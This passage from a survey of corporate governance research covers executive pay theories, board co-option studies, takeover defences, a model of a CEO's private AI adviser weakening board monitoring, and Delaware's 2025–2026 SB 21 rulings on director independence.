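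Weisbach objects to Bebchuk and Fried's account of what limits executives' power and to their proposed remedies. He argues that they do not explain why high pay for chief executives causes outrage when similar pay for athletes and entertainers does not, or how the outrage harms the company. He is also unsure that reform would help much, because executives' bargaining power develops inside each company, where regulators may be unable to reach it, and public companies have created enormous wealth despite it. But that record does not show how much more shareholders would have earned with stronger boards.

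*CEO Pay Redux* offers some statistical support for the talent-market view. Pay was higher where companies competed harder for executives, and companies that paid more were worth more. Pay did not change significantly when companies adopted takeover defences. The higher pay may not have caused the higher value, however, because a company that expects to do well may pay its chief executive more.

### The decades when pay stayed flat

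The data that best fit Gabaix and Landier's model begin around 1970. Frydman and Saks collected pay data back to 1936 for the three highest-paid officers at 101 large American companies. In 2000 dollars, median pay was $0.74 million in 1950 and $0.82 million in 1970. If it had kept pace with company values, it would have more than tripled by 1968. Median pay then rose by a factor of 4.4 between 1980 and 2000.

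Larger companies paid more than smaller ones throughout, as the model predicts. But the link between pay and general growth became much stronger. A 10% rise in average company value went with a pay rise of a little over 1% in 1946–1975 and about 9% in 1976–2005. Hidden benefits are unlikely to explain the difference, since they would have had to reach $1.6 million per executive by 1968, about twice the reported pay.

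Even the later match may be partly a coincidence, because pay and company values were both rising over time. When Frydman and Saks compared yearly changes in 1976–2005, a 10% rise in average company value went with a rise in pay of about 2%. Gabaix and Landier had made a similar comparison for 1970–2003 and found that pay rose 9% to 11% for the same rise in value, so the estimate depends heavily on the data and method.

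Gabaix and Landier knew of the early figures from a draft and suggested several explanations. More people may have acquired the skills to run a large company. Unions or social norms may have held pay down, or talent may have made less difference to large companies than it does now. American companies may also have promoted their own managers instead of hiring from rivals. Japanese companies did this, and their values soared in the 1980s without a comparable rise in executive pay.

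Promotion from within seems the strongest of these explanations, because the model depends on companies bidding for each other's executives. This explanation also limits the model to times and places where they do so. Frydman and Saks doubted that the explanation was enough, since managers' skills probably became more transferable only gradually, while the trend in pay changed sharply in the 1970s. In slides for the Nobel Symposium on Inequality (2022), Gabaix wrote that company size explains much of the variation in pay "since 1970s at least".

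Like the market view, the managerial-power view does not explain the whole period by itself. Before the 1980s, takeovers and contested elections were rare, boards had fewer independent directors, and institutional investors owned less. Executives should have found it easier to enrich themselves, yet they earned far less and received few options. Frydman and Saks also found that executives earned less where large outside shareholders held more of the company. Those shareholders' average holding fell from 12% in the 1930s to 7% in the 1990s, but they estimate that this decline would have raised pay by only about 5%. Bebchuk and Fried could reply that the public was less tolerant of high pay in the 1950s, but nobody has measured that tolerance.

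### Where the two views disagree

The two views make different predictions about who gets high pay, when pay rises and what form it takes.

| Observation | If influence over boards drives pay | If competition for talent drives pay |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar companies, one with a weaker board | The weaker board pays more, and its pay depends less on results | Both pay about the same |
| All large companies become more valuable | Pay rises if outsiders become more tolerant or executives gain power | Pay rises roughly in proportion, even where boards are strong |
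| A company hires from outside | The newcomer has less influence and should gain less from it | The company must match rival offers, so the newcomer may earn more than an insider |
| Similar people have no board to influence | Their pay need not follow executives' pay | Their pay rises at a similar rate |
| The board chooses the form of pay | It favours pay that is hard to see and easy to cash in | It has no reason to hide pay, and limits early selling |

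A theory of executive pay must also explain how pay relates to company size. If executives took a fixed share of their company's value, a company eight times larger would pay them eight times as much, but it actually pays about twice as much. Gabaix and Landier point out that no model of managerial power had yet explained why pay rises slowly with size across companies but in proportion to it over time.

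Comparing companies with strong and weak boards is the most direct test, but it can understate how much executives' power raises pay. If overpayment at companies with weak boards forces those with strong boards to raise their offers, pay will be too high at both, and the difference between them will reflect only part of the increase.

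## The view that some protection for executives benefits the company

Bebchuk and Fried count a board's leniency as a loss to shareholders. Other economists argue that shareholders can gain from a friendly board, which monitors its chief executive lightly and may keep that person even when a better replacement is available. A chief executive who fears dismissal may demand more pay, hide problems from the directors, or avoid projects that take years to pay off.

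### Job security as a reward for success

*Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998), by Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach, sets out an influential model of how boards lose their independence. In the model, the chief executive and the existing directors negotiate, openly or tacitly, over who will fill vacancies on the board. The chief executive's bargaining power comes from seeming more able than any likely successor.

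*Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2003) describes a sequence in which the board first sees how the company has performed, then either dismisses the chief executive or bargains with them over pay and the board's independence. Later, the board may investigate the chief executive more closely, at some cost, and dismiss them because of what it finds. A more independent board is more inclined to investigate.

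Suppose half of all candidates for chief executive are able and half are ordinary. In the first period, an able executive has an 80% chance of a good result and an ordinary one has a 20% chance. In the second period, an able executive earns the company $120 million and an ordinary one earns $80 million, so a newcomer earns $100 million on average.

After a bad result, the chance that the incumbent is able falls to 20% and expected profit falls to $88 million, so the board hires someone else. After a good result, the chance rises to 80% and expected profit rises to $112 million. The board now expects $12 million more profit with the incumbent than with a newcomer, so the incumbent can bargain.

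But one in five of these successful executives is ordinary and was merely lucky. If the board discovers this, it can hire a newcomer and expect to earn $20 million more. Let *m* be the chance that an investigation uncovers the truth. The investigation is then worth 0.2 × 20 × *m*, or 4*m* million dollars. Suppose it costs 2.5*m*² million, because the last few facts are the hardest to find. The net gain to shareholders is

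4*m* − 2.5*m*²

which is highest, at $1.6 million, when *m* is 0.8.

The chief executive enjoys the job and, if dismissed by the board, would lose the equivalent of $10 million, apart from pay. Scrutiny therefore costs the chief executive the equivalent of 0.2 × 10 × *m*, or 2*m*, million dollars. If the board reduces *m* from 0.8 to 0.7, shareholders lose $25,000 and the chief executive gains the equivalent of $200,000. Providing the same benefit through a pay rise would cost shareholders $200,000.

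The board therefore does better to offer less scrutiny than to offer more pay, until *m* reaches 0.4. At that point shareholders have given up $400,000 and the chief executive has gained $800,000. Beyond it, extra pay costs less. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) gives the general reason, which is that every dollar of salary costs a dollar, while a small step away from the board's preferred level of independence costs almost nothing.

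The lighter scrutiny still does some harm, because it raises the chance that the company keeps a lucky but ordinary executive from 4% to 12%. Such an executive is entrenched, even though the directors bargained on shareholders' behalf throughout.

The model predicts that boards become less independent the longer a chief executive serves, and add independent directors after bad results. Hermalin and Weisbach wrote in 2003 that strong evidence supported both predictions. *CEO-board dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2020) used data from 1920 to 2011 and found that independence rises when a new chief executive takes over and then falls, and that it falls more after strong performance.

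However, Graham and colleagues found that the fall was small, and that share prices rose when powerful chief executives died in office, which suggests that investors thought those executives had become entrenched. Celentano (2020), in *How do Independent Boards Affect Shareholder Value*, estimated a related bargaining model and concluded that most of what the two sides bargain over goes into the chief executive's pay. This fits poorly with the idea that boards would rather concede independence than raise pay.

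Bargaining is also hard to distinguish from the influence that Bebchuk and Fried describe. Both lead to friendly boards around long-serving executives, and in both cases the executive's success is likely to come before the friendly board, because executives who fail early seldom stay long enough to reshape a board.

### Why an executive might hide problems from a tough board

Directors both advise and monitor the chief executive. Many run other companies and can judge a plan to enter a new market, but they depend on the chief executive to tell them about it. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2005, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007), Adams and Ferreira showed how this dependence could make a tough board worse for shareholders.

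In their model, a company must choose a project. The chief executive knows which group of projects is worth considering. The directors can find the best project in that group, but only if they know which group to search. The chief executive's taste in projects differs somewhat from the shareholders', and the chief executive also enjoys being in charge.

In this model, the board tries to take control of the decision from the chief executive, and a more independent board tries harder. If it fails, it advises the chief executive instead. A chief executive who shares information therefore gets better advice, but also gives the board more reason to overrule them. The chief executive risks losing control of the decision rather than losing their job.

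Let *V*₀ be the uncertainty about the best project if the chief executive keeps quiet, and *V*₁ the uncertainty that remains if the chief executive shares information and the board gives advice. Let *p* be how much sharing raises the chance that the board takes over, and *b* the value the chief executive places on control. The chief executive shares information if

(*V*₀ − *V*₁) + *p* · *V*₁ ≥ *p* · *b*

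The first term is the benefit of better advice. The second is the benefit of a better-informed choice if the board takes over. The right-hand side is the expected loss of control. If *V*₀ is 10, *V*₁ is 4 and *b* is 30, the chief executive will share information only if doing so raises the chance of the board taking over by no more than 23 percentage points. A more independent board makes *p* larger, so above some level of independence the chief executive stops sharing information.

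Shareholders then have to weigh the information a friendlier board would hear against the toughness it would give up. A friendly board is not always better. If the chief executive cares little about control, even a fully independent board will get the information. If the chief executive cares a great deal about control, the board might have to be so weak to get the information that shareholders would rather have an independent board without it.

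Some European countries, such as Germany, separate the jobs of advising and monitoring executives by having a supervisory board oversee a separate management board. Adams and Ferreira found that this arrangement can suit shareholders when the chief executive values control highly, because the chief executive can speak freely to advisers who cannot overrule them. But the supervisors may learn too little to monitor well.

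The economists Andres Almazan and Javier Suarez identified another problem with strong boards, which Adams and colleagues describe. Suppose a chief executive can make an effort that improves the company's prospects, but an equally valuable opportunity that needs a different leader may arise later. A strong board can then threaten dismissal and force the chief executive to accept lower pay, whether or not they made the effort. Since the effort earns them nothing, they will not make it. A weak board would dismiss them only if the new opportunity were clearly better, so the effort protects their job.

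These models show that shareholders might choose a friendly board, but not that they chose the friendly boards that exist. Adams and Ferreira acknowledge that shareholders may have little effective control over who sits on the board, and the lack of rival candidates in most elections supports this.

### Adding a private AI adviser

In the working paper *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, last revised in August 2026, Ferreira and Li (2025) study a related model in which a chief executive who asks for advice risks losing the job. They then give the chief executive an AI adviser that the board cannot observe.

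The chief executive first works to find a possible deal, such as an acquisition, then tries to assess it and checks the result. A chief executive who cannot assess the deal can ask the board for help, but asking reveals a weakness. Someone who has failed to assess one deal has a one-in-three chance of assessing the next one alone, compared with one in two for a newcomer. A board that acted purely for shareholders would therefore dismiss anyone who asked. To keep executives asking, shareholders choose a board that will sometimes let those who ask stay.

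Ferreira and Li's graphs use particular values, which are easier to follow if a successful deal earns the company 100. Finding a deal then costs the chief executive 2 in effort, and keeping the job is worth 4.8 to them. The board succeeds with 60% of the deals it helps with. The best arrangement for shareholders is a bonus of 4 for a successful deal and a board with a 50% chance of dismissing an executive who asks for help. For an executive who cannot assess a deal, asking is worth

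0.6 × 4 + 0.5 × 4.8 = 4.8

This is exactly what the executive would get by staying silent and keeping the job. If the board were any tougher and the bonus stayed the same, the executive would say nothing.

High severance pay could also solve this problem, since an executive with a large enough payoff would not fear dismissal. Ferreira and Li assume a limit on severance, citing American tax penalties and the objections of firms that advise shareholders how to vote. Without that limit, shareholders could have a fully independent board and still hear about problems, as long as they valued monitoring more than the executive valued the job.

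The AI adviser has two capabilities. Its skill-augmenting capability makes the executive better at assessing deals, as a good tool would. Its problem-solving capability lets it assess some deals by itself, as a coworker might, including some that the executive cannot assess.

Suppose the AI can solve 20% of the deals that the executive can't. Staying silent is now worth 0.2 × 4 + 4.8, or 5.6, while asking the board is still worth 4.8. The executive stops asking, so shareholders have to choose a friendlier board to get the information back. Because the job is now safer, a smaller bonus is enough to make the executive look for deals. But a smaller bonus also reduces the executive's gain from the board's help, so the board has to be friendlier still.

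Better skills have a similar effect. A more capable executive succeeds more often, so needs a smaller bonus to make the effort worthwhile. The smaller bonus makes the board's help less valuable to the executive, and shareholders have to accept a friendlier board.

The table shows the results for Ferreira and Li's values. In the last column, the AI also lets executives assess deals that are 50% harder.

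| | No AI | AI solves some deals alone | AI also improves the executive's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the executive can assess a deal without the board or the AI solving it | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| Chance of dismissal after asking the board for help | 50% | 28% | 23% |
| Overall chance of dismissal | 25% | 14% | 8% |
| Bonus for a successful deal | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

The executive ends up no better off, because lower pay cancels out the extra security. Shareholders lose from the AI's problem-solving capability, because they keep more executives they would be better off replacing. But they gain overall from its skill-augmenting capability, because better decisions and lower pay outweigh the loss from keeping those executives.

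In the model, executives still bring every deal they cannot assess to the board. But they could turn to the AI instead, so shareholders have to weaken the board. Ferreira and Li therefore attribute the damage to the AI's "availability, not its use."

Directors can use AI too, and if it makes them better advisers, executives gain more from asking for their advice, so shareholders can choose a tougher board. But for that to happen, the board has to improve by considerably more than the executive's AI does. Suppose the AI's success rate rises from 20% to 30% and the board's rises from 60% to 70%, while the executive's own skill stays the same. The chance of dismissal after asking still falls, from 28% to 26%.

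AI that helps directors find problems themselves makes no difference in the model, because the executive already has enough reason to report them. In an article for the ECGI, a corporate governance institute, Ferreira doubted that AI would favour boards over executives enough to reverse the effect, because chief executives use it daily while most independent directors work part-time.

Ferreira and Li derived all of this mathematically and did not observe it in real companies. Testing it would be difficult, because a company whose chief executive uses AI heavily probably uses it elsewhere too, which could affect profits and governance in other ways. The result also depends on the board remaining a better adviser than the AI. If the AI became better, the executive would have no reason to ask the board for advice, however friendly the board was.

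### Arguments for takeover defences

A friendly board does little to protect executives if a hostile bidder can buy the company and replace them. Staggered boards and poison pills make such takeovers harder, and their defenders argue that shareholders benefit.

One argument is that shareholders may mistake investment for failure. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 if it finishes developing a new product, but the work will depress profits for three years. Shareholders cannot tell whether profits are low because of the product or because of bad management, so the price falls to $70. A bidder who knows the reason offers $80. Shareholders accept, losing $20 a share. A chief executive who expects this might cancel the product, even if the shares are then worth only $90, because higher profits will keep the bidder away.

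*Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia* (Stein, 1988) examines how the threat of a takeover can lead managers to favour short-term profits over the company's long-term interests. How serious this problem is depends on what shareholders believe, how much inside information bidders have, and how much managers care about keeping control.

Cremers and Sepe (2016), in *The Shareholder Value of Empowered Boards*, argue that takeover defences let shareholders commit to a long-term plan. Shareholders might want to promise not to sell to a bidder or vote out the directors when the price dips, but they have no good way to bind themselves. A staggered board makes the promise more credible because it delays any change of control. Cremers and Sepe think such a commitment matters more as companies invest in new technology that outsiders find hard to value.

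Critics reply that a low share price is often a sign of bad management. If share prices are roughly right, the threat of removal should fall mainly on executives who deserve it. A failing executive can also blame poor profits on long-term investment, and the same defence protects executives who are making such investments and those who only claim to be. Bebchuk and other opponents of Cremers and Sepe argue that protection makes directors less accountable, which gives managers less reason to work hard.

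Accurate share prices may not be enough to stop short-term behaviour. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) presents a model in which managers sacrifice good investments to raise current profits, even though investors see through it. Suppose investors know that companies usually add $2 million to this year's profit in this way, so they treat a reported $12 million as $10 million. A company that reports $10 million without cutting investment then looks as if it earned only $8 million, so its managers cut investment too. Takeover defences would help only if managers care about the current share price because they fear a takeover. Managers who plan to sell their own shares soon would have the same incentive even without a bidder.

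Takeover defences may also help shareholders get a higher price. Small shareholders each decide alone whether to accept an offer, and may sell for fear of being left with a few shares in a company the bidder controls. Large investors may also be too willing to sell. *Are Takeovers Hostile to Economic Performance?* (1986), an article in the magazine *Regulation*, described the complaint that pressure for quick results made institutions eager to accept even a small premium over the market price. A board with a poison pill can refuse the first offer and look for a better one. If the shares trade at $50, the board might get an offer of $55 raised to $65.

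However, a board that can refuse a low bid can also refuse a good one, and the executives who would lose their jobs help advise it. Defences may also discourage bidders from making an offer. In this example, the board triples the shareholders' gain from $5 to $15 a share, so shareholders benefit from the defence only if more than a third of the takeovers still happen. This calculation omits any effect on companies that would never have received a bid. Shleifer and Vishny list the threat of a takeover among the pressures that make managers serve shareholders, so a defence could lower performance at those companies too.

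A third argument concerns promises to employees, suppliers and customers. An employee may spend years learning skills useful only at one company, or a supplier may buy equipment that serves only one customer. They will do so only if they trust the company to reward them later, because a contract cannot cover every situation. Once the employee or supplier has invested, shareholders could gain if the company broke its promise.

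Shleifer and Summers (1988), in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers*, argue that shareholders can make a company's promises to workers and suppliers credible by appointing managers who will keep them and then entrenching those managers. A manager who has spent 20 or 30 years at the company, with help from colleagues, may feel bound to them even when breaking a promise would be profitable. A hostile bidder can remove that manager, cut wages and keep the savings. If workers and suppliers expect this, they will be less willing to commit themselves to the company.

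Shleifer and Summers used an example to show that broken promises could account for much of the premium bidders pay. A company has sales of $100 a year, pays $70 in wages and $20 for materials, and makes a profit of $10. If investors require a 10% return, it is worth $100. Paying workers 5% too much costs $3.50 a year and lowers the company's value by 35%. Spending half its profits every year on projects worth half their cost lowers its value by 25%. A modest wage cut can therefore raise the share price more than ending substantial waste, but much of the gain from the wage cut comes at employees' expense.

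The economist Michael Jensen, whom Shleifer and Summers quote, disagreed about the source of the gains from takeovers. He argued that takeovers raise share prices because they make companies more productive. If so, a takeover defence mostly protects waste. Some apparent broken promises may also be useful changes, for example if the workers who lose their jobs soon find equally good ones elsewhere.

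Protecting managers who keep promises also protects managers who overpay staff to avoid conflict. An executive may also make such promises partly to become harder to replace, as Shleifer himself argued a year later with Vishny.

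## Do chief executives choose the directors who judge them?

Before 2002, many American chief executives openly helped choose directors. Some sat on the nominating committee, and others ran companies without one. *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members* (Shivdasani and Yermack, 1999) compared appointments at both kinds of company with appointments at companies whose committee excluded the chief executive.

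When the chief executive was involved in choosing directors, companies appointed fewer independent directors and more "gray" outsiders, who did not work for the company but had a conflict of interest, such as a business tie to it. These companies' share prices also reacted less favourably when they appointed an independent director. In a 1998 draft, Shivdasani and Yermack added that these independent directors were more likely to sit on many other boards, which would leave them less time for each one.

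The share-price result is especially useful because all the directors compared counted as independent. Investors apparently expected less of those the chief executive had helped to choose. But companies that let the chief executive take part may have differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of that involvement.

### What the 2002 reforms left in place

After a series of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, and the NYSE and Nasdaq introduced the requirements for independent majorities and independent nominations described earlier. Chief executives' formal involvement in nominations fell quickly. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) reports that about 54% of the companies in its sample either had the chief executive on the nominating committee or had no such committee in 1998, compared with 1.9% in 2010.

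PwC's *Serving on and chairing the nominating/governance committee* points out that stock exchanges require little of nominating committee members except independence. A chief executive can still suggest candidates and object to others. In 2011, Hewlett-Packard's nominating committee let the new chief executive, Léo Apotheker, join a temporary group that looked for directors. The group chose four people with professional ties to Apotheker, and investors criticised the board heavily.

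In *Searching for Directors*, Ferri, Ou and Wang (2025) describe that case and measure how common such influence is. They used disclosures required by a 2003 federal rule, which makes companies report who recommended each new independent director. Companies disclosed this for only 5,590 (27%) of the 20,746 such directors appointed from 2010 to 2019. Search firms had recommended 42% of those 5,590, existing independent directors 29%, chief executives 15% and other executives 5%.

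Executives recommended about a fifth of the new independent directors whose recommender is known. The true share is probably higher, because there is some evidence that companies are less likely to disclose a recommendation when it came from the chief executive.

Ferri and colleagues found little evidence that chief executives' recommendations help boards by bringing in able people whom the other directors do not know. Directors recommended by chief executives had no more executive experience than those recommended by independent directors, and they had less board experience and smaller networks. Share prices did not react better to their appointment. These recommendations were more common where the chief executive was powerful, for instance where he or she also chaired the board. Once appointed, these directors drew more opposition from shareholders at elections, which suggests that they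 sided with management.

Of the directors whom search firms recommended, 26% had a direct connection to someone on the board, and in 70% of those cases the connection was to the chief executive. About 18% of search-firm recruits were therefore directly connected to the chief executive. The same calculation gives about 21% for people whom independent directors recommended, so hiring a search firm made little difference in this respect.

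The study covers only candidates who won seats, and boards chose how to search for them, so it cannot show that a recommendation from the chief executive makes a director more lenient.

### Directors who joined before and after the chief executive

Coles and colleagues worked around missing disclosures by using the dates when directors joined the board. They call a director "co-opted" if that person joined after the current chief executive took office, whoever made the recommendation. They reason that a chief executive at least approves the slate of nominees, and shareholders nearly always elect it. They studied companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American companies, from 1996 to 2010.

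They used two main measures:

co-option = directors who joined after the chief executive took office ÷ all directors

non-co-opted independence = independent directors who were already on the board ÷ all directors

Consider an invented board of ten. The chief executive was already a director before getting the top job.

| | On the board before the chief executive took office | Joined afterwards |
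|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 | 4 |
| Not independent | 2 (the chief executive and a retired executive) | 1 (the finance chief) |

Co-option is 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5, and non-co-opted independence is 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3. Both are close to the study's averages of 0.47 and 0.35. Seven of the ten directors are independent, so the board easily meets the exchanges' requirement, but only three of those seven joined before the chief executive took office.

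If two of those three retire and the board replaces them with other independent directors, it still has seven independent members, but co-option rises to 0.7 and non-co-opted independence falls to 0.1. Similarly, in the data, the share of independent directors stayed at around 69% however long the chief executive had served, while the share who were independent and had joined before the chief executive kept falling.

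Coles and colleagues then tested whether co-opted boards treat chief executives differently. They compared each company's board in different years and controlled for the share of independent directors, the company's size and the chief executive's time in office, among other things.

The clearest difference was in turnover-performance sensitivity, which is how much the chance of dismissal rises as the company's share returns over the past year fall relative to the market. When co-option rose by one standard deviation, or about three seats on a board of ten, this sensitivity fell by almost two-thirds. On a board of only co-opted directors, it nearly disappeared. The overall share of independent directors had no significant effect on it.

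The same three-seat increase in co-opted directors was also associated with about 7% more pay for the chief executive, or $345,000 a year. The extra pay does not seem to compensate for risk, because co-opted boards did not tie more of the executive's wealth to the share price, and by some of the study's measures they tied less of it.

Companies with more co-opted boards also invested more in buildings, equipment and other physical assets, about 3% more with three additional co-opted seats. This could be the empire-building that critics of powerful executives expect, or it could be good investment that a hostile board would have blocked. Coles and colleagues could not tell which. The result also disappeared when they compared companies within an industry instead of comparing each company with itself over time.

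### Why the date of appointment might matter

Coles and colleagues separated independent directors who joined the board before the chief executive took office from those who joined afterward. Boards with more independent directors who joined afterward had a weaker link between performance and dismissal, higher executive pay and more investment. Boards with more independent directors who joined before showed the reverse.

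Coles and colleagues attribute this to loyalty. The earlier directors hired the chief executive and owe them nothing, whereas the later ones may owe their seats partly to the chief executive. The opposite result would also have been plausible, since the earlier directors might be reluctant to admit they hired the wrong person.

Directors who join under a chief executive could be slow to dismiss that person for reasons other than a sense of debt. People usually look at a company and its leader before joining the board, and may join because they like the chief executive's strategy. The measure also counts everyone who joined after the chief executive took office as co-opted, including people the chief executive had never met. Executives recommended only about a fifth of the new directors in Ferri and colleagues' sample, so loyalty for a personal recommendation probably cannot explain the whole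 pattern.

### Using the 2002 rule change as a test

A company's circumstances could affect both its board and how it treats its chief executive. For example, a chief executive who is doing well may gain influence over appointments and also earn more. Coles and colleagues therefore looked for a change in co-option that the chief executive had not caused.

New listing rules required companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that lacked one in 2001 generally complied by adding new independent directors, all of whom joined after the sitting chief executive. The reform was meant to make boards more independent, but it also increased the share of co-opted directors, meaning those who joined after the chief executive took office.

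However, other reforms arrived at the same time and could have affected pay and dismissals directly. Coles and colleagues estimated the effect of those reforms from companies that already had a majority of independent directors. Suppose that, at these companies, the estimated effect of co-option on pay rose from 0.2 before 2002 to 0.3 afterwards. The 0.1 increase would be due to the other reforms. If the figure after 2002 was 0.9 at the companies that had to change their boards, subtracting 0.1 would leave 0.8 as the effect of co-option.

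| Outcome | Main analysis: three more co-opted seats out of ten | Test using the 2002 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Link between poor returns and dismissal | Almost two-thirds weaker | Also weaker, but with borderline statistical significance |
| Chief executive's pay | About 7% higher | Also higher, and statistically significant |
| How much of the executive's wealth depends on the share price | No clear difference | No clear difference |
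| Investment | About 3% higher | Higher, but not statistically significant |

The test gives the strongest support to the result on pay. But the estimated effect on pay was 0.84, compared with 0.23 in the main analysis. At 0.84, three more co-opted seats would raise pay by about 30%, which is hard to believe for companies in general. Companies that still lacked an independent majority in 2001 may have had unusually powerful chief executives, who kept their influence over the new appointments.

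### Problems with the result on dismissal

Co-option almost inevitably rises with a chief executive's time in office, because directors appointed earlier retire. Successful chief executives also last longer, and a board that has seen eight good years has reason to forgive a bad one. A weaker link between performance and dismissal could therefore reflect either a sensible judgement about a proven executive or the bargaining over independence described in the previous section.

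Coles and colleagues tried to separate the effect of co-option from that of time in office in several ways. They controlled for time in office throughout. They also estimated how much co-option to expect after a given number of years and used only the difference between a board's actual co-option and that estimate. If chief executives with six years in the job typically have co-option of 0.5, a board at 0.7 counts as 0.2 above normal. The results were mostly similar, but the result on dismissal was no longer statistically significant in one version, which also let other features of the board affect the link.

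They then tested time in office without co-option. It had no effect on pay or investment, so long service cannot easily explain those results. But it weakened the link between performance and dismissal, much as co-option had. The objection about long service is therefore strongest for dismissal, the result that matters most for entrenchment.

The study's definition of dismissal adds to the problem. Companies often describe a dismissal as a resignation, so Coles and colleagues treated every departure before the age of 60 as forced and all others as voluntary. They called this rule approximate and noted that other researchers had used similar ones. By this rule, chief executives were forced out in 2.5% of company-years, between the 1.9% and 3.0% that two other studies found.

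Although the total is similar, the rule may still misclassify individual departures. It does not count the dismissal of a 62-year-old after a terrible year. Long-serving chief executives are more likely to be over 60 and to have co-opted boards, so the rule could make those boards look more lenient than they are. It also counts a 57-year-old who leaves a thriving company by choice as dismissed. If such departures are more common after long service, they would also weaken the apparent link between dismissal and performance.

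One result in the study fits this concern. At companies whose shares had matched the market, chief executives left before 60 more often when the board was more co-opted. If co-opted boards simply protected their chief executives, these departures should be less common. Part of the explanation may be that, within one company, co-option is usually highest just before a chief executive leaves.

Coles and colleagues also checked whether co-opted directors were simply new to the board and slow to react. Directors' average time on the board had no effect on the link between performance and dismissal, which counts against this explanation.

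Coles and colleagues also reported preliminary signs that co-option might help some companies. Among companies where the chief executive's knowledge of the particular business seemed to matter most, those with more co-opted boards had higher market values relative to their assets. This would fit the argument that some executives invest more in a company when their jobs are safe, but they did not publish the detailed results.

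Recent papers mostly apply the measure to new questions instead of repeating the original tests on newer data. *Co-opted Boards and the Obfuscation of Financial Reports* (Tunyi, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) studies how readable companies' reports are, and *Co-opted boards and anti-takeover provisions in US firms* (Miah, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) studies takeover defences. The evidence on dismissal and pay therefore still rests largely on data that end in 2010.

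### Friendships and shared backgrounds

A director can be close to the chief executive without having a financial tie or having joined the board after the executive took office. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It Pays to Have Friends*, looked for shared backgrounds between independent directors and chief executives of large companies, such as the same university or military service. Boards that were socially as well as formally independent paid their chief executives less, and their dismissal decisions depended more on performance.

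This comparison has the same weakness as the ones above, because people with similar backgrounds might also choose to work at similar companies. Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Governance*, addressed this partly by examining what happened when directors died or retired. When a director who knows the chief executive dies, the board loses a tie for a reason unrelated to how the company is run. They concluded that ties between directors and chief executives lowered company value, particularly where other checks on management were weak. However, directors seldom die in office, and retirements may be related to how the company is run.

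### When Delaware law counts a director as disinterested

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs when their shareholders can challenge a deal between the company and one of its executives, such as a large share award. Courts are much less likely to interfere if disinterested directors approved the deal. In March 2025, Delaware passed a law, SB 21, that changed its test for whether a director is disinterested. According to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026), many observers saw the law as an attempt to keep companies that were considering moving to other states after recent court decisions.

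Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, as amended, presumes that a director of a listed company is disinterested in a deal if the director is not a party to it and the board has found that the director meets the stock exchange's independence criteria. To overcome this "heightened" presumption, a shareholder needs "substantial and particularized facts" showing that the director has a material interest in the deal or a material relationship with someone who does. A friendship counts as material only if it would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity.

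The law also provides that nomination by a person with an interest in the deal is not, by itself, evidence against a director. A shareholder who challenges a chief executive's share award therefore cannot rely only on the chief executive having proposed the directors who approved it. Research on selection suggests that such nominations are informative about boards in general. But a court has to judge individual directors, and a nomination is weak evidence about any one of them.

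The Delaware Supreme Court upheld SB 21 in February 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*. As Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* explains, the court rejected arguments that the law was unconstitutional because it took power from the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, and because it cancelled claims that shareholders already had.

In June 2026 a Court of Chancery judge became the first to interpret the new presumption, in *Ayers v. Foley* (Will, 2026). The case concerned Fidelity National Financial, an insurance company. Its founder and former chief executive, William Foley, was still chairman and had told a journalist that he was moving away from his public companies. Foley asked for shares worth $60 million, and two board committees approved $50 million over three years to keep him.

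A shareholder sued on the company's behalf without first asking the board to do so, which required showing that at least six of the eleven directors could not consider the claim impartially. Foley was one of the six, and the shareholder accepted that five other directors were independent of him, so the shareholder had to show that none of the remaining five could be impartial. Will found that the facts alleged about three of them were too weak and dismissed the claim over Foley's award. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *First Court of Chancery Decision Interpreting New DGCL Amendments Provides Greater Certainty* lists ties that did not suffice, including serving on other boards together, business relationships and joint investments in sports teams.

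The compensation committee gave each outside director a special share grant of $100,000 at the same meeting where it backed Foley's award. The shareholder first called this an exchange of favours but later withdrew the claim, accepting that Foley had no power to grant the directors anything. Will treated the two decisions as separate. The claim over the directors' grants could continue because the committee members had approved grants to themselves.

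SB 21 also created "safe harbors", which protect a deal from challenge if the company follows certain steps. Will held that the presumption applies outside them too.

A second case, *Dodiya v. Franklin* (Will, 2026), shows how this can protect directors even when the approval process goes badly wrong. According to the complaint, the chief executive of Whole Earth Brands, a sweetener company, secretly sent confidential information to his father's firm, which then bid for the company. The board discovered the leak and suspended him, but later let him see sensitive material again while it was still negotiating with his father. It then told shareholders that the company had given him no information about the sale process.

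In August 2026, Will ruled that the safe harbors did not apply at that stage, because the board might have been grossly negligent and might have misled shareholders before they voted. But the judge dismissed the claims against five of the seven directors, who were disinterested and whom the shareholder had not accused of bad faith. The claims could continue against the chief executive and a director who had secretly negotiated a $1.4 million consulting agreement. That director had recommended the chief executive for both the board and the top job. Sidley's *Strayed from the Path* notes that Delaware courts have only begun to interpret the amended law. Later rulings may narrow the protection it gives.

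## Are failing chief executives kept too long?

Boards of large American companies dismiss about 2% of their chief executives in a typical year. Finance professor Lucian Taylor told the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton that people tend to take such figures as proof of leniency, although nobody has a benchmark for the right number. A board has no reason to dismiss an excellent executive, and may need years to be sure that an executive is poor. Researchers therefore have to count the dismissals that happen, then estimate how many a board acting for shareholders would make.

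### Counting dismissals

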